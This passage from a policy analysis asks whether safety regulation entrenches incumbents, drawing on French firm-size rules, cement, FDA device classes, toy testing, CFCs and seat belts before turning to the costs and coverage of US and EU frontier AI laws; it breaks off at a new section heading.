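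Consistent with this, Aghion and colleagues found that the rules discouraged minor innovations but not radical ones, judging how radical a patent was by how often later patents cited it or how new its wording was. They estimate that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss came from individual firms innovating less once they reached a certain size, because the duties, like a tax, took a share of any further gain. Only a small part came from fewer firms entering or growing large.

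A threshold thus spares firms below it but discourages some of them from crossing it. The size of this effect depends on the duties that apply above the threshold. A duty to file one report would deter only firms close to the threshold, whereas duties that grow with the firm also reduce the reward for growing further.

### When a rule raises the cost of entry

The long-term evidence on entry comes from a very different industry, cement. In *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, Ryan (2012) studied American producers of Portland cement, the ordinary kind used in concrete, after Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Regulators usually ask engineers what it will cost existing plants to comply. Ryan also examined how the rules affected companies' decisions to build a plant, expand or leave the industry.

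Ryan modelled cement producers as anticipating their competitors' reactions, and used the producers' actual decisions to estimate their costs. The main finding is that the amendments significantly raised the sunk cost of entry, the money a company must spend to start producing and cannot recover if it leaves. Fewer companies then find a plant worth building, so the market can end up with fewer producers and less cement. Ryan estimated the resulting loss to buyers and producers at $810 million to $3.2 billion.

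Existing producers had already built their plants, so the higher entry cost protected them even if complying was expensive. An engineer's estimate would include the cost of compliance but not this protection. This is better evidence of entrenchment than anything in the GDPR studies, because it covers entry over many years, not just the first few months. But it depends on the model fairly describing how cement companies make decisions, since nobody can observe the plants they would have built under the old law.

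### From millions of firms to a handful

The GDPR applies directly to small firms, which is why it could raise their data costs more than those of large firms. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law, applies to only a handful of frontier developers, and generally not to the start-ups that build on their models. Findings about the GDPR's direct costs for small businesses are therefore a poor guide to how such laws affect downstream AI companies.

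The behaviour of websites may apply better to AI, because websites were customers choosing suppliers. A bank choosing an AI model might prefer a well-known developer because it expects that developer to handle any legal trouble. A smaller developer could then lose the contract even if the law exempts it. Investors could also become wary of the whole industry, as they may have done with European start-ups. But the GDPR made websites themselves liable for how they shared data, whereas SB 53 puts its duties on the developer, so an AI company's customers have less reason to cut suppliers.

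Cement resembles frontier AI more closely in having few producers and high start-up costs. Ryan's result would apply if a safety law noticeably increased what a developer must spend before it earns anything. Requiring developers to publish documents probably adds little compared with the cost of training a frontier model, but requiring them to build secure facilities before training could add a lot.

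The French evidence is relevant to any AI law with a coverage threshold, but economists will have trouble measuring the same effect among AI developers. Aghion and colleagues could compare thousands of firms on either side of 50 employees. Few AI developers are likely to be near a given threshold at any time, and if one delays a large training run, it may be impossible to tell whether the cause was the law, a shortage of chips or a change of strategy.

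## Product-safety rules: medical devices, toys and refrigerants

Studies of pollution and privacy rules rarely separate careful firms from careless ones. The history of product safety is more helpful because recalls and injury reports often show which companies sold something dangerous. But good statistical studies exist only for medical devices. For toys, refrigerants and seat belts, the evidence is mostly a record of what companies, officials and campaigners said and did.

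### The first device of its kind

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, generally only have to register with the agency. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval based on clinical evidence. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of mostly young companies in which the FDA process cost an average of $24 million for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device.

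Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology*, found that between 1977 and 2007 the first Class III device in a new category waited 7.2 months, or 34%, longer for approval than the second. That delay is 16% to 21% of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself. The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), estimates that such a delay costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market. Fierce Biotech's *Study* puts Stern's figure at $6.7 million, on top of an average cost of $94 million. Earlier research found the opposite pattern for new drugs, with the second drug for a disease waiting about a week longer than the first.

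Stern used data on 183 heart devices to test whether FDA reviewers need more time to understand a new technology. The test relied on the fact that the FDA sometimes puts a familiar technology in a new category. For example, it first approved an implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984, but later gave some models a new category because of design changes such as a second electrode. The first device in a new category waited five to seven months longer, even after Stern accounted for whether the FDA already knew the technology. Being first with the technology made no detectable difference, but this result is weak because the sample included only eight broad technologies, each with one first device.

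Written guidance seems to have mattered more. In 2008, after receiving five applications for drug-coated stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, the FDA published its criteria for judging them. Stern examined this and similar guidance for other heart devices, and found that approval times fell by about six months, or 41%, compared with similar devices without guidance. Only 15 devices in the sample came after the guidance, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

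The pioneer thus bears the burden of teaching the regulator how to judge a product, and its competitors benefit. Stern found a hint that people in the industry understand that one company's approval can make the next one's easier. Members of FDA advisory committees who had financial ties to device companies were 18% more likely to vote for a new device, and the pattern came from votes for competitors' products.

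Small private companies made up 7% of pioneers and 14% of followers under Stern's strictest definition. Under a looser definition the shares were 17% and 23%, and that gap could be due to chance. Small companies may also avoid new categories because the research costs more, so the approval process probably explains only part of the gap. Stern did not measure how careful the companies were, and a pioneer could wait longer than its followers even if its device was safer.

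### What happened when the FDA eased its rules

Rogers studied what happened when the FDA moved existing types of device into a lower class. The FDA moved twelve types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and several dozen from Class II to Class I. Rogers compared them with similar types whose class didn't change.

The move from Class III to Class II raised the number of new companies entering a type of device from about one every ten years to about seven. Companies with the least experience of FDA procedures increased their submissions by roughly 850%, while the most experienced increased theirs by about 50%. Rogers checked 20 new makers of spinal implants and found only one subsidiary, which suggests that large companies did not produce this pattern by setting up subsidiaries. Established device companies also expanded into the reclassified types, so the old rules had protected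 whoever was already selling a particular device, not large companies in general.

This is strong evidence for the entrenchment claim. Unlike the GDPR studies, it shows an increase in entry that lasted for years after the burden fell. Prices support the claim less clearly. They did not change noticeably after devices moved from Class III to Class II, but outpatient procedures using devices that moved from Class II to Class I became 32% cheaper. Rogers used a language model to match devices to procedures for that estimate. When human coders did the matching, the fall was only about 13%.

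Rogers found no consistent change in serious injuries after devices moved from Class III to the lighter rules of Class II, though the preferred estimate suggests a rise in hospitalisations. After devices moved from Class II to the still lighter rules of Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71%, and companies became about twice as likely to file patents that emphasised safety.

Rogers attributes the improvement mainly to the courts. FDA clearance had given manufacturers a defence when injured patients sued, and they lost that defence when their devices moved to Class I. Suppose a device has a 1% chance of causing $100 million in damages, and a $300,000 redesign would halve that chance. For a company that could pay the damages, the redesign saves $500,000 on average and is worth doing. A company with only $5 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the redesign saves it just $25,000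 on average.

The data fit this account. Safety improved more at large companies than at small ones, and a larger share of the claims against small companies ended in bankruptcy after the change. When the FDA eased its rules in 2015 for devices that no longer had the legal defence, safety did not improve, so competition or new inventions alone are unlikely to explain the earlier gains. In this case, removing a rule let in new companies and gave established ones a reason to take more care.

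However, the FDA had chosen devices that it already considered fairly safe, and their age also mattered. Rogers estimates that moving a type of device from Class III to Class II makes it more dangerous until the type has existed for about 30 years. For moves from Class II to Class I, the threshold is about 63 years. These thresholds are rough, but frontier AI models are far younger than either. Developers are still discovering how these models fail, and testing before release is most useful at that stage.

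### Mattel and the toymakers

In 2007, Mattel, the largest American toymaker, issued six recalls covering more than two million toys because of lead, which can cause irreversible brain damage. Several dozen other companies also recalled products. Congress responded in 2008 with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which set strict limits on lead and on phthalates, chemicals used to soften plastic. It also required companies of every size to have an accredited outside laboratory test their children's products.

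The law made an exception for "firewalled" laboratories, which a manufacturer may own if it shields them from pressure to change their results. Mattel lobbied hard for this provision, according to Claims Journal (2009). The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which enforces the law, then approved seven Mattel laboratories, the first to qualify.

*Accreditation of Seven Laboratories As "Firewalled" Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (Ewell, 2009) describes how the commission's staff reached their recommendation. The law allowed an in-house laboratory only if it would protect consumers at least as well as an independent one. The laboratory also needed procedures for reporting any attempt to influence its results, including a confidential option for employees. Four senior officials read training materials, attendance records, manuals and organisation charts, and voted unanimously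 for all seven. Each laboratory also had a standard technical accreditation, which required re-examination at least every two years. But the officials judged Mattel's independence safeguards from documents Mattel supplied.

Michael Green of the Center for Environmental Health told the Los Angeles Times (*Third-party safety tests not required for Mattel*) that Mattel, a principal source of the problem, had gained an advantage over smaller companies, which had to pay outside laboratories. Mattel replied that having experts close to its production lines let it do more testing than any other toy company. It had paid a $2.3 million penalty for breaking the lead-paint ban, but had issued no further lead recalls by August 2009. The commission approved two more Mattel laboratories in 2010, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal.

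The exception caused much of the anger, but Mattel's size probably gave it a bigger advantage. Before the testing rules took effect, Claims Journal (2009) reported that the tests would cost large manufacturers $300 to $4,000 per toy. Even at $4,000, testing a design that sells 500,000 copies costs less than one cent per copy. A craftsman who pays $300 to test a design and makes 50 copies spends $6 per copy. Mattel could have paid an independent laboratory for every test and still had far lower testing costs per copy than the craftsman.

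Small makers had mostly not caused the problem. In The Christian Science Monitor's *A new law hurts small toy stores and toymakers*, a founder of one small company said they had started it because they were "sick of unsafe toys" and now expected the law to close it. In MPR News' *Some small toy makers not happy with new toy-safety law* (2008), the founder of the Handmade Toy Alliance said that all its members supported the safety standards but objected to how the law made them prove compliance. A board member later made the same argument in Senate testimony, which put the alliance's membership at 592 businesses. Some of these businesses may have overestimated how careful they were, since a toymaker who never tests paint cannot be sure it is free of lead. Still, this is the clearest case in the evidence of a rule burdening companies that had not caused the harm.

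Official estimates supported their complaint about cost. Of the 705 American makers of dolls, toys and games, 694 had fewer than 500 employees (Federal Register, 2011). Commissioner Nancy Nord, who voted against the final testing rule, cited a staff calculation that a hypothetical small manufacturer would spend 11.7% of its revenue on tests (CPSC, 2012). The staff warned that a cost of 1% of revenue could reduce a company's profit by a fifth, which implies a profit margin of 5%. At that margin, the hypothetical manufacturer would lose 6.7% of revenue unless it raised prices. The staff expected some companies to stop making children's products.

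It is much less clear how many actually stopped. In ABC News' *Toy Safety Rules Play Grinch for Artisans*, an American toy-shop owner said some small European makers had left the US market to avoid the cost of testing. But he was campaigning against the rules, and a few withdrawals do not prove that Mattel faced less competition, since somebody who sells dolls one at a time takes few sales from it. The law could be unfair to small makers without entrenching the largest one, unless it also stopped small companies from growing into serious competitors.

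### How Congress eased the burden

The U.S. Congress amended the law in August 2011 through *Public Law 112-28*, which created a category of small-batch manufacturers with total revenue of no more than $1 million a year. If they make no more than 7,500 units of a product a year, the commission must offer them a cheaper way to show that the product complies or, if none is practical, exempt them from third-party testing for it. The revenue limit includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large toymaker cannot qualify through a small subsidiary.

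Small-batch makers still had to meet the same safety limits. They also needed outside tests for some of the most serious dangers, including lead paint, and for durable baby products such as cribs. Congress made it cheaper to prove that a toy was safe without allowing the toy to be more dangerous, so it avoided the problem in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, where an entrant gains by being less safe.

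By 2019, about 2,300 businesses had registered for the relief as small-batch manufacturers, according to CPSC's *Regulatory Flexibility Act Review of Testing and Labeling Regulations*. Many other small manufacturers earned too much to qualify, and testing remained a significant cost for some of them. A toymaker with $3 million in revenue, for example, gets no exemption and must spread its testing costs over far fewer sales than Mattel. Trebbi and colleagues found a similar pattern in American regulation generally, with medium-sized firms bearing the heaviest burden.

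The commission also reduced costs in ways that did not depend on a company's size. It decided that materials such as wood and most fabrics contain too little lead to need testing. It allowed a toymaker to rely on a supplier's test results for a component, so one test of a batch of paint could serve every company that bought it. Large companies saved money too, but small ones probably gained more relative to their sales, and they did not have to stay below a size threshold to keep the savings. Some manufacturers still struggled to use the component rule. Commissioner Anne Northup had pointed out in a CPSC statement that small firms often lack the influence to make suppliers provide compliant materials.

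### DuPont and the ban on CFCs

DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were widely used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont disputed the evidence and opposed regulation for years, but in 1986 it called for international limits. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, which initially aimed to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In March 1988, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

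A popular explanation is that DuPont was ahead in developing CFC substitutes and wanted a ban to create a market for them. DuPont did have a commercial reason to support a rule. The substitutes cost more, so few customers would switch while CFCs were cheap and legal. DuPont also had the laboratories and money to develop new chemicals, which smaller CFC producers generally did not. And it wanted international limits, which makes sense for a company worried that an American rule would let its European competitors keep making CFCs.

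The history fits less well with the idea that DuPont had a secret lead. DuPont looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely gave up around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. A company that expected to profit from a ban would hardly have stopped that work and spent the next few years opposing one. The British company ICI also developed the main replacement for refrigerators and car air conditioners at about the same time as DuPont. In early March 1988, DuPont still told US senators that the science did not justify a complete phase-out. It changed its position within weeks, after an international scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning.

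Scientific evidence and the growing likelihood of regulation probably explain the timing of DuPont's change of position better than a lead in substitutes does. DuPont could afford the change because it was able to make substitutes, and CFCs were only about 2% of its sales. The ban then created a market for substitutes in which DuPont and other large chemical companies had a strong position. DuPont was an incumbent that gained from regulation, but its long opposition makes it a poor example of a careful company.

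Johnson Wax is a better example. It announced in 1975 that it would remove CFCs from its aerosols, three years before the United States banned most such uses. The ban forced slower competitors to make the change Johnson Wax had already made.

### Whether buyers pay for safety

Careful companies would have less need of a rule if customers already rewarded safety. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) uses well-known examples from the car industry to argue for positive incentives in AI safety. In 1956, Ford promoted a package of safety features called Lifeguard and offered seat belts for an extra $9, but the campaign gave it no advantage over its competitors. Henry Ford II reportedly complained that his executive Robert McNamara was "selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars".

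Three years later, Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt, made it standard, and let other manufacturers use the design. American law did not require seat belts in new cars for another nine years. Arbel argues that the gamble succeeded because Volvo became one of the world's most recognised car brands.

Neither case proves much about buyers. Many things besides safety affect car sales, and Chevrolet might have outsold Ford that year whatever Ford advertised. Volvo's reputation grew over decades and owed something to other qualities of its cars. The two cases may not conflict, since a company can be outsold one year and still benefit from a reputation for safety much later, though a young company that needs revenue soon may not be able to wait.

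Car buyers could see whether a car had a seat belt, but an AI developer's customers can't easily check how careful the developer has been. So even if Volvo profited from its seat belt, an AI developer would probably find it harder to profit from similar care.

### What the test costs and who goes first

The table compares the cases on three features that influenced who gained.

| Case | What regulators examined | Cost at different scales | Effect of going first |
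|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk medical devices | The product, through clinical evidence, under criteria that were often unclear | Largely fixed for each device | Punished by a longer wait |
| Toys | The product, but mainly documents when approving Mattel's laboratories | Largely fixed for each design | A good record did not reduce testing |
| CFCs | The chemical itself | Developing substitutes favoured large producers | Johnson Wax had already made the change |
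| Seat belts | Whether the car had them | Mostly a cost per car | Little visible gain for Ford, perhaps a lasting one for Volvo |

Testing the product instead of the paperwork does not by itself protect small companies. A lead test checks the toy itself, but its cost threatened careful toymakers that had few sales to spread it over. Testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities is also largely a fixed cost, so a new frontier developer would be in the same position as a small toymaker.

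Start-ups that build on somebody else's model could be better off if regulators let them rely on the original developer's tests, as toymakers can rely on a paint supplier's. One set of tests could then cover hundreds of products, but only for dangers that the start-ups' own changes do not affect. A company that retrains a model to give medical advice would still have to test the advice.

The device evidence is most relevant to proposals to license AI models, because a licence, like FDA approval, would have to come before release. The first developer to seek approval for a new kind of model could spend months helping officials decide what to test, while its competitors prepared to follow. A careful developer that volunteered for review early could suffer most. Stern's results suggest that a regulator could shorten that wait by publishing its criteria before the first application arrives, but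 the regulator may not yet know what the criteria should be for a new kind of model.

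## What frontier AI rules cost and whom they bind

American frontier AI laws are much lighter than the FDA's rules for high-risk devices, because no developer has to wait for a regulator to approve its model. California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they wrote and report serious incidents. Most of the cost is staff time, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The heavier duties apply only to companies that already have large revenues.

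### The three state laws

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of California's SB 53, including its thresholds of 10^26 operations for coverage and $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier duties. Dunne (2026) thinks the states probably coordinated the laws.

The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model has to give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.

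A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has few duties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires it to publish, with each new model, its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Most companies selling a model would publish all this anyway. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks.

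Large developers must also publish a safety framework explaining how they decide that a model is dangerous, what they then do about it, how they use outside experts, and how they protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model. They must review the framework every year, publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Neither California nor New York requires any particular test, as Gluck notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. A large developer therefore determines much of its own compliance costs when it writes its framework. States can fine it for breaking that framework, so a developer that promises more also takes on more legal risk.

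The states differ mainly in the requirements they add. New York and Illinois make large developers register and share the cost of running the programme. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls a notable difference from the other two laws. New York's costs are the hardest to predict, because its Department of Financial Services has broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

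A developer can write one framework for all three states and report every incident within 72 hours, which also satisfies California's 15-day limit. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), if the federal government introduces equivalent incident-reporting rules, all three states can let developers follow those instead. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

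### Europe, Congress and the White House

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, whatever the developer's revenue. Developers must test these models for serious risks, reduce those risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and includes a safety framework similar to the American ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points to signs of an emerging consensus around such frameworks.

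US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties. Every developer above 10^26 operations would have to report incidents and publish information about its models, including risk assessments. Large developers would also need a published framework and an annual audit. Very large ones would have to hire a government-licensed organisation to assess continuously whether they were keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines that level as low enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk.

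The FRONTIER Act would require more incident reports than the states do. Illinois's law, for example, requires a developer to report stolen weights or a loss of control only if somebody dies or is hurt. The bill would require a report either way. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

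Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House agreed a voluntary framework with leading AI companies in August 2026 but kept the details private, and that smaller developers were unhappy about it. Secrecy can protect incumbents even when a rule costs little, because companies that weren't involved can't prepare for requirements they haven't seen.

The table compares the rules whose terms are public.

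| Rule | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Light duties above 10^26 operations; full duties if revenue also exceeds $500 million a year | Framework, risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Same thresholds | Similar, but reports within 72 hours, plus registration and a fee | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
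| Illinois's SB 315, in force from January 2027 | Same thresholds | As in New York, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Strictest duties above 10^25 operations, with no revenue threshold | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | Light duties above 10^26 operations; "large" above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years; "very large" above $5 billion and $10 billion | Reports for all; framework and audit for large; licensed assessor for very large | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

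Like other fixed costs, fines with a fixed maximum weigh less on bigger companies. Europe's maximum grows with revenue, although the alternative maximum of €15 million could ruin a small developer.

### Counting revenue or spending

The FRONTIER Act would sort developers differently from the state laws. A start-up that spends $1.5 billion of investors' money on AI over three years and earns $60 million in total has only the light duties under the state laws, but would need a framework and an annual audit under the FRONTIER Act. A software company with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent $300 million on AI and trained one frontier model would have full duties under the state laws and light ones under the FRONTIER Act.

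Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, said in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that basing coverage on research spending would spare smaller innovators from red tape. It does spare firms that spend little, and it also covers well-funded start-ups that revenue thresholds miss, which makes sense if danger depends on what a company builds rather than what it sells. But a developer has to pass both tests, so one that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would still have only the light duties.

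The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts spending on security and evaluation towards its $1 billion threshold, so safety work can push a careful developer over it. A company that spends $970 million on training and $40 million on safety tests and security would cross the threshold, while one that spends the same on training but only $10 million on safety tests and security would stay below it. Few developers will be close enough for this to matter, but leaving safety spending out of the count would avoid the problem.

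### Where the cost estimates come from

The most direct estimate for a frontier law came from language models. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked leading models to read an early version of the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates were 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At about 2,000 hours per full-time employee per year, the first year would require the work of roughly half to one and a half full-time employees.

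That version of the bill required third-party audits, prescribed testing procedures and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. New York has since dropped these requirements, so the estimate may be too high for the law that takes effect in January 2027. The estimate also covers only hours of work, not computing power for tests or changes to the model.

Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total, for between zero and 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides the total by 15 to get 333 hours per company. If only five companies had to report, it would be 1,000 hours each.

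Rinehart then asked three language models the same question. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart concludes that language models consistently predict much higher costs than officials do, but ChatGPT's figure was below the official one. The estimates differed fourfold for a single reporting rule, so these models can't give a reliable estimate for a longer law. Nobody checked their answers against a real company's records, and the models may have been repeating official estimates from their training data.

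Estimates from companies have problems too. Three trade groups told the Commerce Department that 5,000 hours was far too low. The chief executive of Pundi X put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, but Pundi X helps shops accept cryptocurrency and isn't a frontier developer. Officials' estimates can be wrong in either direction. When the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork in 2018, it found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

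Developers' records from SB 53's first year would be better evidence than any of these estimates. Until somebody collects those records, it is useful to ask whether even costs at the high end of the estimates would keep a company out of the market.

### Paperwork and the cost of a training run

At $200 an hour, 2,810 hours of work costs $562,000. That rate is about twice what California's economists assumed for lawyers in their study of the state's privacy rules.

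Reaching 10^26 operations would take ten thousand chips about four months, or about 28 million chip-hours. At $2.50 an hour, renting the chips would cost about $70 million, so the paperwork would add 0.8%. It would add 4% if the company paid outside lawyers $1,000 an hour to do all of it.

The largest training runs probably cost far more than that. Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI projected in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The paperwork would add 0.06% to the cost of a $1 billion run at $200 an hour, and 0.28% at $1,000 an hour. These percentages overstate the burden, because developers also spend a great deal on research, failed experiments and salaries.

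The smaller run is the better test of the entrenchment claim, since a new company is more likely to start with a run that size. A developer that rents 10,000 chips at $2.50 an hour spends $600,000 a day, which is more than the entire first-year paperwork estimate. A start-up that can afford four months of chip rental will rarely give up because of one more day's cost. Doing the paperwork separately for each of the three states would cost about $1.7 million, or 2.4% of the cost of the $70 million run. The state laws also exempt a start-up with revenue below $500 million from most of the duties the estimate covers.

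Europe's threshold could matter more to a newcomer. A training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million at the same rental price, so $562,000 of paperwork would add 8%. The AI Act also requires developers at this scale to test their models and reduce the risks, which could easily cost more than the paperwork. A company that can spend only $7 million on a training run might notice these costs, but a company close to the American threshold mostly would not.

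### Audits, security and delay

Audits could cost more than writing a framework. Illinois requires the auditor to have experience with experts in frontier safety and no financial interest in the developer, and few organisations may meet both conditions. If a yearly audit cost $2 million, that would be 0.4% of revenue for the smallest developer that would need one.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a start-up that had spent $1 billion on AI could need an audit even if its revenue over three years was only $50 million. Three audits at the same price would cost 12% of that revenue but only 0.6% of the AI spending. The share of spending is probably the better guide to whether the company could keep operating, because a start-up like this depends on investors' money. An audit would deter it only if its investors were already close to withdrawing their support.

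Fees to fund the state programmes could also exceed the cost of the paperwork. If New York's new office cost $10 million a year and eight large developers shared this equally, each would pay $1.25 million. That would be only 0.25% of revenue for the smallest developer the fee could apply to.

Security could cost much more than paperwork, but the state laws only require large developers to explain how they protect their unreleased models and then to do what they said. If a rule required every developer to spend an extra 10% of its training costs on security, a $70 million run would cost $7 million more, which is over 12 times the paperwork estimate. If the rule instead required a special building before training could begin, the cost might be the same for a small developer as for a large one. A newcomer would then face the kind of entry cost that Ryan found in the cement industry.

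A delay could cost even more. A start-up that had to keep those 10,000 rented chips idle for a month while it waited for permission would lose $18 million. An established developer would lose less in proportion, because it could keep selling its existing models. None of the state laws creates such a wait, since developers can publish their reports on the day of release. The FRONTIER Act would let the government order a suspension of up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and up to 90 days on a final one. The government could renew a suspension only after a new finding. Because the Act requires a risk that severe, most developers would never face an order.

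The present rules therefore cost too little to keep many companies from reaching the frontier. A licence that made developers wait for approval could keep many out.

### Rules for companies that use AI

Small firms have more reason to worry about rules for particular uses of AI, because these apply even to companies that have never trained a large model. For example, California's privacy rules require risk assessments and let people opt out of automated decisions about things like jobs and loans. In an article on US compliance costs, Rinehart explains how economists working for the state estimated what these rules would cost.

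After asking people in the industry, the economists estimated that risk assessments would take each business 120 hours in the first year, or $6,768 at an average of $56.40 an hour. For automated decisions, they relied largely on their own judgement and assumed 240 to 360 hours of programming, or $21,874 to $32,810. Rinehart points out that many small businesses would have to hire a consultant at perhaps $148 an hour, which would raise the cost of the risk assessment to $17,760.

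These sums are modest for one company, but the rules could cover up to 52,326 businesses. The economists estimate that the two requirements would together cost about $1 billion in the first year. If eight frontier developers each spent $562,000 on paperwork, the total would be $4.5 million, less than 0.5% of that estimate.

Rinehart calculates from the state's estimates that the risk assessments alone will cost $4 billion to $7 billion over ten years in today's money. That total appears to be about ten times too high. The state expected the assessments to cost $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year, which adds up to at most $765 million even before discounting future costs. Rinehart's total for automated decisions appears to be too high by about the same factor.

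A small company could pay up to €400,000 to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to a widely quoted estimate in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The estimate is for a company with €10 million in revenue that uses one high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants. Most of the money would go towards setting up a quality management system, a set of procedures for checking a company's work, which a study for the European Commission had estimated would cost up to €330,000. Laurer, Renda and Yeung (2021) replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* that the €330,000 estimate applies only to companies that don't already have such a system.

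The European figure also does not measure what the AI Act costs frontier developers, because the Commission's study came out before lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models.

State rules on the use of AI also differ more than the frontier laws do. A company that sells hiring software across the country may need to follow different rules in California and Colorado, and it can't reuse a frontier developer's safety framework to comply. The FRONTIER Act would override only state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, although its sponsors say it would prevent a patchwork of state laws. States could still regulate how companies use AI, so most of the relief would go to frontier developers and very little to start-ups that build on their models.

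### Who falls outside the rules

A frontier developer with $490 million in annual revenue has almost no duties under the state laws, even if its model is as dangerous as a larger competitor's. California and Illinois also impose their main fines only on large developers, so a smaller developer would not face them for failing to publish its short report. The exemption protects careless entrants as well as careful ones, so the law does not help a careful entrant by making careless ones match its precautions.

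A group can't avoid the full duties by training its models in a small subsidiary, because the revenue of companies under common control counts too. An investor's minority stake normally doesn't amount to control, so a start-up with a rich investor can remain below the $500 million revenue threshold. Few AI companies are likely to limit their revenue just to avoid writing a framework, although economists have seen firms hold themselves just below other thresholds.

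Compute thresholds exclude developers that build capable models with little compute. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's answers. The legal definitions count the operations used to train a model and to modify it afterwards, but don't mention those used to train the larger model that produced the answers. A distilled model could therefore be nearly as capable as the original and still fall below 10^26 operations. Rinehart noted that the early RAISE bill also covered models built on top of the ones it regulated. The amended law, however, defines a frontier model only by training compute.

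The definitions in the California and New York rules exempt companies that adapt another developer's frontier model. California counts the computing power the company itself used or intends to use, and New York leaves out companies that only host, license or build on another developer's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

These gaps could widen or narrow. As chips get cheaper, more developers will be able to afford 10^26 operations, and KPMG expects the number of companies above the thresholds could rise rapidly by 2030. But as training methods improve, developers will need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability. California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they could use this power to exempt more developers but not to cover a dangerous model trained with less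 computing power.

On paper, the rules cover foreign developers too. New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated in the state, and SB 53 isn't limited to Californian companies. But a Chinese developer can publish its model's weights online, and an American company can then run the model on its own computers. The American company isn't a frontier developer, and the Chinese one may have no office or assets in the United States for a state to seize.

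American frontier developers would then face competition from models whose makers had followed none of these rules. This limits how well the rules can protect incumbents, because customers could switch to a foreign model if prices rose. It also limits how much the rules can help careful developers, since states may not be able to reach the competitors that most need to catch up.

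## What AI companies ask for and what they do

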